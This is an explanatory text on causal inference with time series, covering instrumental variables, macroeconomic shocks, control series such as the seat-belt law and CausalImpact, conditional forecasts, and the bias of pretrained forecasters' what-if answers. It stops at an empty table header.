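Deaton (2010), in *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development*, attributes many doubtful instruments to confusion between external and exogenous variables. Following the economist James Heckman, he calls a variable external if the variables in the model do not cause it, and exogenous if it is uncorrelated with the error in the equation of interest. When the head office fixed advertising a year ahead from the festival calendar, advertising was external but not exogenous.

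In Deaton's example, an economist wants to know whether railway stations reduce poverty in Chinese cities. An earthquake that destroyed some stations is external, because neither poverty nor railways cause earthquakes. But earthquakes also make people poorer in other ways, so the earthquake is not exogenous. Studies of whether foreign aid raises growth have a similar problem. Many use an indicator for Egypt as an instrument, because the United States gave Egypt a great deal of aid after the Camp David accords. Egypt's growth did not cause the accords, but the instrument is valid only if being Egypt affects growth through aid alone, which Deaton finds absurd.

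Data can't settle the question. When researchers have several instruments, they often check whether these give similar estimates, but instruments with the same flaw will agree. Suppose the newspaper and the radio station both give the shop larger discounts in weeks of high demand:

d₁ = z + e₁, d₂ = z + e₂, x = d₁ + d₂ + v,

with sales again y = x + 2z + u and every noise term of variance 1. Each discount used as an instrument gives an estimate of 1.67. The agreement is perfect, and the true effect is 1.

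Deaton adds that even a random number can fail as an instrument if the effect varies and people know it. Suppose advertising adds 3 units to sales in half of all weeks and 1 unit in the other half, and the manager knows which weeks are which. A coin flip decides whether the newspaper offers a discount. The manager always advertises in the productive weeks, but in the others she advertises only with the discount. The discount therefore changes her decision only in weeks when advertising adds 1 unit, so the instrumental-variable estimate is 1, although the average effect over all weeks is 2. Carlson and Shephard prove a time-series version of this result. If the discount never discourages advertising, the estimate is the average effect in the circumstances where the discount changes the decision. Deaton doubts that this average is what a policymaker usually wants. The owner could use it to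 decide whether to accept the newspaper's discounts, but not whether to advertise at all.

### Shocks instead of exogenous variables

Hardly any variable in a whole economy is exogenous. A central bank changes interest rates because of inflation and unemployment, and interest rates then affect both. Many macroeconomists therefore look instead for exogenous shocks, the parts of a variable's movement that are unpredictable and unrelated to other disturbances. Stock and Watson write in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Causal Effects in Macroeconomics Using External Instruments* (2018) that "the macroeconomist's shock is the microeconomists' random treatment". They imagine a central bank that sets its interest rate by a rule and then adds a randomly chosen amount. In the shop with hidden demand, where x = z + v, advertising is not exogenous, but the manager's whim v is. An analyst who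 could observe v and regress sales on it would find the true effect, 1.

Researchers can usually measure only part of a shock. One common measure is how much interest rates move around a Federal Reserve announcement, which misses what officials reveal in speeches. In the shop, suppose the analyst has only a noisy record of the manager's whim, s = v + e, where e has variance 1. Regressing sales on s gives 0.5, because half of the variation in s is noise. If the analyst uses s as an instrument for advertising instead, the estimate is

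Cov(s, y)/Cov(s, x) = 1/1 = 1.

Stock and Watson call such a measure an external instrument because it comes from outside the system of macroeconomic variables. This use of "external" is different from Deaton's. Their instrument also has to be exogenous. In a time series, it must be correlated with the shock of interest, uncorrelated with other shocks of the same date, and uncorrelated with all shocks of other dates.

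The last requirement does not arise in cross-sectional studies. An instrument is usually unrelated to future shocks, since nobody can predict them, but it may well be related to past ones. An analyst can test for this by checking whether past data predict the instrument. If they do, adding past values to the regression may solve the problem. In their study of American monetary policy, Mark Gertler and Peter Karadi constructed the announcement series in a way that left it correlated with earlier monetary shocks, and Stock and Watson recommend including the instrument's own past values.

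Local projection with instrumental variables traces an effect over time by repeating the regression for sales one week later, two weeks later and so on, with the same instrument for this week's advertising. In the shop with feedback, the one-week estimate converges to 0.9, the total effect, which includes the effect of the manager's later reactions to the shock. Stock and Watson also describe a more precise method that uses the instrument inside a vector autoregression. It requires that the analyst can recover the true shocks from current and past data, so that seeing the shocks themselves would not improve a forecast. A Hausman-type test checks this assumption by comparing the two estimates.

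A shock can be news of a future change. For example, when a government announces spending that will begin a year later, households and investors can respond at once. Stock and Watson date such a shock to the day the news arrives and scale it by its later effect on spending, so that present outcomes are not modeled as depending on future spending.

A shock is a departure from the usual rule, so its estimated effect does not show what a new rule would do. If customers respond only to surprises, for example, even a correct estimate based on the manager's whims would mislead an owner who plans to raise the budget permanently.

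## Control series that an intervention leaves untouched

When a government passes a law or a firm starts a campaign on a known date, an analyst can estimate the effect by forecasting what would have happened without it. The estimate is the actual outcome minus this counterfactual forecast. The forecast usually relies on a control series, an outside series that moved with the target before the event. For a campaign in one town, the control might be sales in a town without the campaign. In this use, a control series is "exogenous" if the event did not change it.

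*When are time series predictions causal?* gives a formal definition. Let x(t+h; a) be the value that x would take h weeks later if somebody set the assignment in week t to a. The series x is exogenous if

x(t+h; a) = x(t+h; a′)

for any two values a and a′, in every week and at every horizon. For example, a series that depends only on its own past and its own shocks satisfies this condition. Carlson and Shephard trace the idea of exogeneity as invariance at least as far back as Herbert Simon's work in 1953.

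Unconfoundedness depends on how somebody chose the campaign, whereas this condition depends on whether the campaign changes another series. In the shop with hidden demand, demand is exogenous to advertising in this sense because advertising does not change it, but demand still confounds the effect of advertising. When the lottery assigns advertising at random, the number of visitors is still not exogenous to advertising if advertising brings people in.

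### From a forecast to an effect

Suppose the shop runs a four-week campaign and a sister shop in another town does not take part. The analyst fits a model to the weeks before the campaign and finds y = 10 + 0.8x, where y is the shop's sales and x is the sister shop's, both in thousands of euros. To check the model, she refits it without the last few months before the campaign and forecasts those months from the sister shop's actual sales. If these forecasts are consistently too high or too low, the model is likely to make the same mistake during the campaign. She then forecasts the campaign weeks from the sister shop's actual sales, subtracts the forecasts from the shop's own sales and adds up the differences.

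| Week | Sister shop's sales | Forecast without the campaign | Actual sales | Gap | Cumulative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 55 | 54 | 60 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 60 | 58 | 63 | 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 45 | 46 | 48 | 2 | 17 |

These are ex post forecasts, which overstate how well a model would have predicted in real time. They suit this analysis because the analyst wants to know what sales would have been given the weather and state of trade that actually occurred, and the sister shop's later sales reflect both. If she had used only what was known at the launch, she might have assumed normal sales of 50 at the sister shop and forecast 50 every week. She would then have estimated the effect as 25 instead of 17, because she would have included 8 units of sales that good trading conditions would have brought anyway.

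The coefficient of 0.8 should be a predictive slope and does not have to be a causal effect. The sister shop's sales do not influence the shop's sales, but both respond to the same conditions.

The margin of error around the four-week total depends on whether forecast errors persist from week to week. If each weekly error has a standard deviation of 2 and the errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 4. If half of each error carries over into the next week and the weekly standard deviation is still 2, the total has a standard deviation of 5.7.

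### When the intervention moves the control

Write y₀ and x₀ for what the two series would have been without the campaign, and suppose that

y₀(t) = c + w·x₀(t) + n(t),

where n averages zero. The campaign raises the target by τ and shifts the control by s. The analyst sees x₀ + s and forecasts c + w(x₀ + s), so the gap is

y₀ + τ − c − w(x₀ + s) = τ − ws + n.

The estimated effect is therefore off by −ws. If the campaign adds 5 units a week to the shop's sales and draws 2 of them from the sister shop, then s = −2 and the estimate is 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 6.6, although the two shops together gain only 3. If instead people in the other town hear the advertisements and spend 2 units more at the sister shop, the estimate is 3.4.

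More data from before the campaign would not reveal this bias, because s is zero until the campaign starts. The analyst has to use outside knowledge to judge whether the campaign could affect the control.

*Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) sets out two requirements for a control. It must respond to the other events that threaten the comparison, and the intervention must not affect it. These requirements often conflict. A shop across the street has the same weather and festivals but may lose customers to the campaign. A shop in another country loses no customers to the campaign, but its sales barely reflect local conditions.

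### The British seat-belt law

On 31 January 1983, Great Britain made seat belts compulsory for front-seat occupants of cars and light vans. Harvey and Durbin (1986), in *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties*, used monthly data to estimate how casualties changed for various groups of road users. They used a structural time-series model, which divides a series into components such as a slowly changing level and a seasonal pattern, and compared it with the standard ARIMA approach. A separate official analysis, *Road Casualties in Great Britain During the First Year with Seat-Belt Legislation*, used monthly figures from January 1979 and allowed for trends, seasons and possible links with traffic volume. It found clear reductions in casualties among drivers and front-seat passengers.

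The data set described in R Documentation's *UKDriverDeaths* shows how hard it can be to choose a control. Its series include the petrol price, the distance driven, casualties among rear-seat passengers and the number of van drivers killed. A British seat-belt law could hardly have changed the petrol price. Van drivers share the roads and the weather with car drivers, but the law covered them too. If the law had cut deaths by the same share in both groups, a forecast of car drivers' deaths based on van drivers' deaths would have shown no effect.

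The law may have affected even rear-seat passengers, a seemingly better control because it did not cover them. According to one theory, drivers who wear belts feel safer and drive less carefully, which puts other people at greater risk. Suppose front-seat and rear-seat casualties normally rise and fall by the same percentage, and the law cuts front-seat casualties by 20 percent but raises rear-seat casualties by 5 percent. A forecast of front-seat casualties based on the rear-seat series would then be 5 percent too high, and the estimated reduction would be 1 − 0.80/1.05, or about 24 percent, instead of 20 percent.

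Wagenaar, Maybee and Sullivan (1988), in *Mandatory Seat Belt Laws in Eight States*, analysed monthly deaths from January 1976 to June 1986 in the first eight US states to require belts in front seats. As comparison groups, they used rear-seat passengers, pedestrians and cyclists, and neighbouring states. If a law made drivers more careless, it could affect the first two groups. It would have little influence on driving in neighbouring states, but those states may have different weather, traffic and policing.

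### An advertising campaign with a randomised check

Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, turned the counterfactual forecast into a general method, which Google released as the R package CausalImpact. Their model combines a drifting level with a regression on control series. When there are many possible controls, it gives each one some probability of having a coefficient of exactly zero and averages the forecasts over different sets of controls. The method then simulates thousands of paths that the target might have followed without the intervention and subtracts each one from the actual series. Because each path covers the whole period, the margin of error for the cumulative effect accounts for errors that persist from week to week.

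Brodersen and colleagues tested the method on a six-week campaign of search advertisements in the United States. The experimenters had ranked 190 market areas by sales, paired them and randomly chosen one of each pair to receive the advertisements. The outcome was total clicks from Google's results page to the advertiser's site, including unpaid clicks, because some people who clicked on an advertisement would otherwise have clicked on an ordinary result. Brodersen and colleagues combined the clicks from the 95 treated areas into a single series and analysed it twice, first using the untreated areas as controls and then using only the volume of searches related to the advertiser's industry.

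| Analysis | Extra clicks | Increase, with 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised comparison | 84,700 | 19% to 22% |
| Forecast from untreated areas | 88,400 | 22% (13% to 30%) |
| Forecast from industry searches | 85,900 | 21% (12% to 30%) |

A single campaign is too little evidence for their conclusion that the counterfactual approach had made the randomised experiment unnecessary. The forecast from industry searches came within about 1 percent of the randomised estimate, but its own interval ran from 12 to 30 percent, so the close agreement was partly luck. The experimenters had also chosen the treated areas at random, so local events were unlikely to favour those areas, whereas they could if a firm picked its own markets and dates.

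The industry searches were a sensible control because one advertiser is unlikely to move a whole industry's search volume, so s should be close to zero. But they did not track a spike in clicks two weeks before the campaign, which appeared in both treated and untreated areas and seems to have been specific to the advertiser. If the spike had come during the campaign, the effect estimated from industry searches would have included it.

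Synthetic control, a related method that Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced in 2003, builds the counterfactual as a weighted average of untreated units. The weights are chosen so that the average resembles the treated unit before the intervention, and they must be nonnegative and add up to one. Brodersen and colleagues drop these two restrictions, so a control can have a different scale from the target or even move in the opposite direction. If the intervention spills over and shifts every control by s, the synthetic control estimate is off by −s, because the weights add up to one.

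In simulations, *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026) found that the choice of software could change the results substantially, especially when the treated and untreated units did not overlap well in their characteristics.

### Whether the old relation would have lasted

The method assumes that the intervention leaves the control untouched and that, without the intervention, the relation between control and target would have stayed the same, so that n still averages zero after the launch. In the simplest version, w is 1 and the gap between the two series would have stayed constant. If the shop's weekly sales rise from 50 to 58 and the sister shop's from 40 to 43, the estimated effect is 8 − 3 = 5. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences and the assumption parallel trends.

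The assumption fails if something else raises sales at the same time, like the new housing estate in the earlier example. If the manager times a campaign that adds 5 units a week to match a festival that adds 3, the estimated effect is 8, even though the sister shop is untouched and −ws is zero. The estimate therefore still depends on why the campaign began when it did. Brodersen and colleagues say their approach avoids the problem of omitted causes when we can assume the treated market was chosen at random.

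Analysts can probe the assumption with placebo tests, which apply the method where the true effect should be zero. For example, an analyst can pretend that the campaign began some months earlier and check whether the method finds an effect. This can reveal a drifting relation between the control and target series, but not a festival that coincides with the real launch or a spillover that begins at launch.

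In a placebo-target test, the analyst keeps the real intervention date but replaces the target with a series that the intervention should not have affected. Brodersen and colleagues did this with the untreated areas, which they forecast from industry searches, and estimated an effect of 2 percent, with an interval from −6 to 10 percent. The test can reveal a coincident event that also affects the placebo target, but an apparent effect could instead come from the intervention itself. If rear-seat casualties had jumped in February 1983, the cause could have been bad weather or less careful driving by people wearing belts.

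Analysts who use synthetic control often treat each control unit in turn as if it had received the intervention, then check whether the real estimate stands out from these placebo estimates. With 19 controls, the strongest possible result is that the real estimate is the largest of 20, which would happen by chance 5 percent of the time if each unit was equally likely to receive the intervention. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (Lei and Sudijono, 2024) studies this small-sample setting, where large-sample approximations are fragile.

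Coglianese and Fang (2026), in *An Evaluation of Difference-in-Differences Methods Using Placebo Event Studies*, ran more than 134,000 placebo studies with 13 methods. They picked American states and dates at random and estimated the effect of a fictitious intervention on unemployment, employment or house prices. No method was always best. Synthetic control and its relatives were sometimes much more precise than the traditional regression and sometimes much less. The choice of state mattered at least as much as the method. Estimates varied less for Texas, Pennsylvania and Ohio than for Nevada, Alaska and Hawaii, probably because large, diverse states are easier to approximate by combining other states. Since the dates were random, the studies measure precision but not the bias that arises when governments pass laws in response to local conditions.

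The relation between the controls and the treated series may weaken even if it holds at first. Brodersen and colleagues simulated a campaign and, 90 days after it began, tripled the speed at which the coefficients on the controls drifted. The estimates of the campaign's effect quickly became much less accurate.

### Comparisons with randomised experiments

The best test of a counterfactual forecast is a randomised experiment on the same intervention. Nassiri, Bayati and Cooprider (2025) used six large experiments for this in *Post Launch Evaluation of Policies in a High-Dimensional Setting*. They set aside each experiment's control group. For each treated unit, they instead selected similar units outside the experiment and used a regression on those units to predict its outcomes. They excluded units with strong connections to the treated ones, because spillovers would have biased the estimates.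 The table compares the results, with an asterisk for estimates significant at the 5 percent level.

| Experiment | Randomised estimate | Forecast-based estimate | After correction for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.14 | −0.28 | not reported |
| B | −1.84* | −1.51* | −1.77* |
| C | 0.17* | 0.31* | 0.20* |
| D | −0.45 | −0.74 | not reported |
| E | −1.48* | −1.36* | −1.43* |
| F | 0.22* | 0.15* | 0.15* |

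The forecast-based estimates had the right sign and significance in all six experiments, but their sizes were often wrong. In experiment C, the estimate was nearly twice as large as it should have been. When Nassiri and colleagues trained the model on data that were three months old, the estimate for C rose to 0.42, and the method also showed a significant effect in the experiment's untreated control group.

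Nassiri and colleagues attribute these errors to methods that accept some bias in exchange for less random variation. This often improves forecasts, but it can increase the error when the analyst adds up the gaps. Suppose one model's weekly errors have a standard deviation of 1 and a constant bias of 0.3, and another's have a standard deviation of 1.1 and no bias. The first model forecasts better, with a mean squared error of 1.09 against 1.21. Over 26 weeks, if the random errors are independent, they partly cancel out, but the bias adds up to 7.8. The typical error in the cumulative effect is then about 9.3 for the first model and 5.6 for the second.

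The correction in the last column penalised models for their average error as well as for the size of individual errors. It also removed the false effect in the control group for experiment C. However, Nassiri and colleagues chose the penalty weight that worked best in their own experiments, so the correction may work less well elsewhere. As in the advertising study, the treated units were chosen at random, so the comparison did not test what happens when a firm chooses them for a reason.

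The stated margins of error can also be too narrow. Recast's *Geo-experiment Simulation Study* tested four software packages on artificial sales data, with a campaign in one market and the others as controls. When the campaign had no effect, CausalImpact reported a significant one in 28 to 30 percent of runs, although a 95 percent interval should produce false positives in only 5 percent. Meta's GeoLift made this error in 3 to 5 percent of runs but missed a true increase of 7.5 percent about nine times out of ten. Recast acknowledges that its data may have suited GeoLift. The simulated markets shared a growth trend and a weekly pattern but no national events, so the controls could not help explain an unusually good or bad day. Real controls are most useful on such days, so the ranking could change with real data.

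## Forecasts for a chosen path of the outside series

When an analyst estimates the effect of a past campaign, the control series has already been observed. Planners instead choose future values for an outside series and want to know how the target will respond, which researchers call a what-if query. A retailer might enter next month's planned prices into forecasting software, note the sales forecast, then enter higher prices and run the model again. A central bank can do the same with a path for its interest rate, and a doctor with a dosing plan. In each case, the difference between the two forecasts is easy to mistake for the effect of the change.

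The difference can even have the wrong sign. Suppose a retailer charges more when it expects strong demand, as in the tissue market that Hong and colleagues simulated. Let x be the price, y sales and z demand, with the other letters as in the shop:

y(t) = −x(t) + 3z(t) + u(t)

x(t) = z(t) + v(t)

A price rise of one unit lowers sales by one unit. But when the price is one unit above normal, demand is on average half a unit above normal, which adds 1.5 to sales, so expected sales are half a unit higher. The best possible forecaster trained on these records would predict that a price rise increases sales, and a retailer who relied on that prediction would keep raising prices. For ordinary forecasting, 0.5 is still the right slope, with a mean squared error of 5.5, compared with 10 for the true effect of −1.

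Medical records can mislead in the same way. If doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, higher doses are associated with worse outcomes even when the drug works.

### Three ways to read a given path

Macroeconomists have made forecasts from chosen paths since at least 1984, when Thomas Doan, Robert Litterman and Christopher Sims used vector autoregressions for "conditional projection". The analyst fixes the future path of one series, and the model forecasts the others given that path. In such a model, every departure from the usual forecast comes from shocks. The retailer's shocks are demand z, the price setter's whim v and luck u. Several combinations of them can raise the price by one unit, and the sales forecast depends on which combination the analyst assumes.

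The classic conditional forecast assumes the most likely combination of shocks that produces the chosen path. Daniel Waggoner and Tao Zha published widely used methods for it in 1999. If the shocks are independent and normal with equal variance, the most likely combination has the smallest sum of squares. To get z + v = 1, the forecast sets z and v to 1/2 each and u to zero. The analyst can instead assume that the price setter's whim caused the whole rise, or remove the pricing rule from the model and set the price directly.

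| How the price comes to be 1 | Demand z | Whim v | Expected sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely shocks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Price setter's whim alone | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Set by hand, do(x = 1) | 0 | no role | −1 |

The earlier advertising example had the same ambiguity. For the same path, expected sales were 10.91 assuming the most likely mixture of luck and whim, and 10.5 assuming the owner set the path.

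### The price puzzle

Now let x be a central bank's interest rate, y inflation and z inflationary pressure that the bank can see coming. With the same equations, a higher interest rate lowers inflation by one unit, but a forecast conditional on a higher rate shows inflation rising by half a unit. Economists call this pattern the price puzzle. *Decision synthesis in monetary policy* (2024) attributes it to forecast errors that mix demand, supply and policy shocks. To fix this, it requires that only policy shocks move the interest rate, so that the rise is the bank's decision and not a reaction to something else.

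Antolin-Diaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramírez (2018), in *Structural Scenario Analysis with SVARs*, show how much a forecast can depend on which shocks are allowed to produce the chosen path. They used a model of American output growth, inflation and the federal funds rate, the Federal Reserve's main policy rate, and supposed that the rate falls to 1 percent and stays there for two years. In the classic conditional forecast, inflation and output were lower than they would otherwise have been. When only policy shocks could produce the path, both were higher.

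Most movements in the federal funds rate are responses to the economy, so two years of low rates would most likely result from weak growth and low inflation. A saver who wants to know what to expect in the years ahead if rates are low needs the classic forecast, while an official who is considering a cut needs the other one. For announcements about future rates, Antolin-Diaz and colleagues borrow the terms "Delphic", for one that reveals what the bank expects to happen, and "Odyssean", for one that commits the bank to a path whatever happens.

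Attributing the path to policy shocks helps only if the analyst identifies those shocks correctly. If the model contains only the interest rate and inflation, and the analyst puts the rate first, as with advertising in the earlier example, the supposed policy shock includes the inflationary pressure z. The shock's estimated effect on inflation is then 0.5, so the price puzzle returns in an estimate the analyst regards as causal.

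### Which readings need causal assumptions

A classic conditional forecast requires no causal assumptions. *Large Bayesian VARs for Binary, Censored and Count Variables* (2025) notes that it depends only on the mean and covariance of the ordinary forecast. In the retail example, the price has variance 2 and covariance 1 with sales, so the slope of sales on price is 1/2. As with the earlier pair of shops, a second retailer could produce the same records even if each one-unit price rise there caused sales to increase by half a unit. The conditional forecast is 0.5 for both retailers, but setting the price one unit higher would change sales by −1 at the first and by 0.5 at the second.

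To give a scenario a causal interpretation, the analyst also restricts the shocks. *Conditional Forecasts in Large Bayesian VARs with Multiple Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2024) combines restrictions on the observed series with restrictions on some of the shocks. Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer (2026), in *Conditional projection methods for large-scale Bayesian VARs*, work out what each kind of scenario assumes. Their model of the US economy has 37 quarterly series, ten common shocks and a separate disturbance for each series, which covers measurement error, among other things.

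If the analyst fixes only the path, the forecasts are the same however the model divides its errors into shocks and disturbances. If the analyst also keeps the separate disturbances at their usual distribution, the forecasts depend on how much of the errors the model attributes to common shocks, but not on the economic meaning of each shock. If only one named shock may produce the path, the forecasts depend on that meaning too. Data on the series cannot determine that meaning, so the analyst has to add assumptions, such as that a supply disruption raises the oil price and lowers output.

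Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer applied this to the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz, using a given path for the price of oil. With the shocks unrestricted, the model produced the path through a combination of an oil price shock and a boom in demand. When only the oil price shock could produce the path, the forecast showed higher inflation and slower growth. The second forecast suits the event better because the closure resulted from a conflict rather than a boom in demand. But it required an initial oil price shock of about six standard deviations, which a normal distribution would produce about once in a billion draws.

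The analyst must also restrict the separate disturbances. If they stay free, the disturbance in the oil price series can produce most of the path by itself, leaving only a small supply shock in a scenario labeled as a supply disruption.

### Policy surprises and announced paths

In the table, sales are the same whether the price comes from the price setter's whim or is set by hand. Sales in the two cases can differ when people notice that the pricing rule itself has changed, as Lucas warned in his critique.

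If the bank's rule pulls the interest rate back towards normal after every departure, holding the rate down for two years takes a downward shock in each of eight quarters. If upward and downward shocks are equally likely and independent, the chance of this is 1 in 256. Well before the two years were over, households and firms would probably conclude that the rule had changed. Their response could then differ from their response to single surprises, which are all that the past data contain.

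Eric Leeper and Tao Zha proposed in 2003 that analysts limit themselves to "modest" interventions, which are too small to change people's view of how policy works. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues generalise the idea by measuring how far a scenario pushes the shocks from their usual distribution. In the retail example, a price four units above normal most likely comes from z = 2 and v = 2. If the price setter's whim alone produces it, then z = 0 and v = 4, a combination whose probability density is about 55 times lower. A large ratio suggests that the scenario is far outside the conditions the model was fitted to. It doesn't show how people would respond, and a small ratio doesn't guarantee that they would ignore the change.

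### What-if queries to pretrained forecasters

Chronos-2, TiRex-2, TabPFN-TS and TimesFM-2.5 all accept a future path for a covariate, so users can ask them what-if questions. Their developers trained them to predict how series continue, using no interventions. A forecaster that minimises squared error on such data gives the expected target given the history and the supplied path. The difference between its forecasts for two supplied paths is therefore a difference between two conditional expectations. Bai proves that, for any network architecture, this difference equals the true effect plus a confounding term, which is zero if the variables in use block every back-door path. In the retail example, better training of the same kind would bring a model closer to 0.5, not to −1.

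The system in Bai's main experiment resembles the shop, except that everything persists over time:

z(t) = 0.6z(t−1) + noise

x(t) = 0.5x(t−1) + αz(t−1) + noise

y(t) = 0.5y(t−1) + x(t) + γz(t−1) + noise

The bias is again the difference between a model's estimates from confounded histories and its estimates from randomised histories, where α is zero. The table compares the pretrained models with a least squares regression that includes the previous period's target. For the last column, Bai removed the effect of x on y.

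| Model | Bias with z hidden, relative to least squares | Share of bias left when the model gets future z | Effect found when the true effect is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.64 | 58% | 0.47 |
| TiRex-2 | 1.34 | 107% | 0.48 |
| TabPFN-TS | 1.00 | 89% | 0.44 |
| TimesFM-2.5 with add-on | 1.26 | 88% | 0.72 |
| Least squares | 1 | 0% | 0.42 |

In the last column, the models had the past of z but not its future. TabPFN-TS cannot use past-only covariates, so its 0.44 comes from a test that supplied the future of z. Least squares estimates no effect in that test. In randomised histories, all four models correctly showed almost no effect.

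Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-2.5 are more biased than least squares because they respond as if they had ignored last period's target. With α = γ = 1 and a long history, regressing y on x and last period's y gives a coefficient of 1.51 on x. Regressing y on x alone gives 2.32, because the coefficient then also reflects the effects of earlier values of x and z. The corresponding estimates from randomised histories are 0.88 and 1.33, so the biases are 0.63 and 0.99. Across the experiments, the three models' bias was 0.94 to 1.17 times that of the regression without last period's y.

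Giving the models only the past of z hardly helped. Chronos-2's average bias fell from 0.77 to 0.73, and TiRex-2's stayed at 0.62. Some bias is unavoidable at longer horizons, because a high planned value of x is evidence of a high value of z that the model has not seen. But at the first forecast step, y depends on the last value of z in the history, so an ideal forecaster would have had all the information it needed. The bias at that step is therefore a shortcoming of the models, not the data.

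Supplying the future values of z should remove the bias at every step, and it did for least squares but not for the pretrained models. Chronos-2 adjusted for z only in part. TiRex-2 relied so heavily on z that it underused x, and its estimate in randomised histories, where the true value was 1, fell from 0.97 to 0.63.

No method can recover an effect that the data do not determine, but Bai found that these models also fell short when the data were sufficient. The test used pairs of systems that, like the earlier pair of shops, had matching variances and covariances of x and y but different effects. Without z, no method could tell the systems apart, including least squares. With z, least squares recovered all of the difference between the effects, while Chronos-2 recovered 75 percent and TiRex-2 recovered 34 percent.

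The networks seem to contain the missing information. A linear classifier applied to Chronos-2's internal activations could tell confounded from randomised histories 96 percent of the time, and the size of the true effect was also largely recoverable. Training to forecast does not reward a network for using this information in what-if queries, because the association gives better forecasts.

### Why the same model can respond too strongly or too weakly

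Won (2026), in *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models*, found what looks like the opposite problem. Won simulated physical systems that respond to an outside force, such as a weight on a spring, and compared the true and predicted changes in output when the future force changed. Chronos-2 predicted changes that were only 0.33 to 0.80 times the true size. More history helped only up to a point. For the weight on a spring, its error after 8,192 observations was still 57 percent of the true effect, whereas an ARX model fitted to 256 observations had an error of 2 percent.

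TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS barely responded. With their default settings, both relate the target to the covariate's value at the same moment, but a push on a weight mostly affects its later movement. When Won gave TimesFM-2.5 the last 32 values of the force as extra covariates, the size of its response became roughly right, but the timing and shape were still poor.

The two studies are consistent because the forces in Won's histories were random noise and therefore unconfounded. In Bai's randomised histories, too, Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and TabPFN-TS responded somewhat too weakly. In confounded histories, the association with z is added to that weak response. In one set of Bai's experiments, where Chronos-2 had the past of z, its estimates of a true effect of 1 averaged 0.75 from randomised histories and 1.72 from confounded ones. At some degree of confounding between these two cases, the errors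 cancel and the estimate is correct only by coincidence.

The errors add up when confounding works against the effect, as it does for a retailer who raises prices when demand is strong. When the true effect was −1 and the confounding was positive, Chronos-2 estimated −0.80 from randomised histories and −0.42 from confounded ones. Its weak response and its reliance on association both pulled the second estimate towards zero. A retailer using that estimate would underestimate how strongly customers respond to prices.

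The weak response also appears in records from real equipment. Bai used data from a small wind tunnel whose fans researchers had driven at random speeds, so each fan's effect on the air pressure was known. The responses of Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 to the intake fan were about 0.2 to 0.5 times the true one. These responses did not change with how closely the two fans' speeds moved together in the history, which suggests that on these data the models largely made little use of the intake fan's speed, and that neither confounding nor adjustment for the other fan explains the weak response.

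In Won's systems, models that forecast well also tended to predict the effects of a changed force well. This is expected when a random force drives the output, because a model must then capture how the output responds to the force in order to forecast it well. In the retail example, by contrast, fitting a model to forecast more accurately makes its estimate of the effect less accurate.

### Benchmarks with known interventions

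*DoTime* (Thumm, Anthony and Chen, 2026) provides simulated series for which the results of interventions are known. One of its test sets covers eight causal structures, including a hidden common cause, a recorded one, an instrument, and a "front-door" structure in which x affects y only through a recorded intermediate variable. Bai ran Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 on this set. The two models predicted the level of the outcome better than any other method, but they got the direction of the effect right in only 68 and 67 percent of cases, against 77 percent for a regression with no adjustment. On series with a recorded common cause, Chronos-2 got the direction right in 68 percent of cases, against 81 percent for a regression that adjusted for that cause.

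Thumm and colleagues also tested whether telling a forecasting model what value someone will set the outside series to improves its forecasts. The direction scores of TabPFN and Chronos-2 were about one point lower with this information. Training made more difference. Of two networks of identical size, the one trained on the results of interventions got the direction right more often than the one trained on ordinary series. When both were trained and tested on the same kind of system, the advantage averaged about nine points, and it was 12 to 17 points for systems with a recorded common cause.

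The advantage did not carry over to two test sets with unfamiliar dynamics. Across all eight structures, a forecast that repeated the past average scored as well as the network trained on interventions. On real dosing records from patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, four of five training runs produced forecasts that correlated well with the measured drug concentrations, but the fifth produced a strong negative correlation. The average error was almost the same as for a forecast that repeated the last measurement.

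*WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can predict the response to covariate values outside the range in its input history. The benchmark uses series from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks, with known responses to covariates added. Each history contains events in which the covariates temporarily move to chosen values. The model then forecasts either a repeat of a past event or a new event with more extreme values. The score is the reduction in error compared with repeating the last observed value.

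| Forecaster | Repeated events | New events |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (language model) | 85% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (language model) | 84% | 43% |
| TS-ICL (pretrained forecaster) | 80% | 24% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 65% | 7% |
| Linear regression | 49% | −7% |

Scores for all models ranged from 48 to 85 percent on repeated events and from −7 to 50 percent on new ones. One of the benchmark's relations shows why new events are hard. The load on each processor core in a data centre is inversely proportional to the number of cores, so it doubles with half the usual cores and quadruples with a quarter. If the history contains only those two events, a straight line through them predicts that the load will rise 5.2-fold with a tenth of the cores, when it should rise tenfold. Adding more events to the history raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8 on new events from 24 to 58 percent.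 Its score fell as more covariates changed at once, from 75 percent with one covariate to 19 percent with five.

Ashok and colleagues set the covariates at random, independently of the target, so the histories resemble experiments. They leave confounded covariates to future work. A model that relied entirely on association could therefore do well on this benchmark and still wrongly lead the retailer to raise prices. The benchmark does test forecasts for covariate values absent from the history, a problem that removing confounding does not solve. A retailer who has always charged between 8 and 10 euros has no direct evidence about a price of 15, even if a lottery chose every past price.

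### Retraining on interventions

Since training on ordinary series produces the bias, one remedy is to change the training data. Bai retrained Chronos-2 on 3,000 simulated series from the randomised system, where the association between x and y no longer includes the effect of z on x. This took five to eight minutes on a laptop's graphics processor, but it made the model worse at forecasting ordinary series. To limit this decline, Bai mixed in artificial series like those from Chronos's original training, a technique called replay, and in one version retrained only a small set of added parameters. The table gives results for one training run of each version, with the decline measured as the rise in error on 200 hourly series from a forecasting competition.

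| Retraining | Bias removed, past of z only | Bias removed, future of z supplied | Rise in forecast error, mean and median | Effect found when the true effect is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
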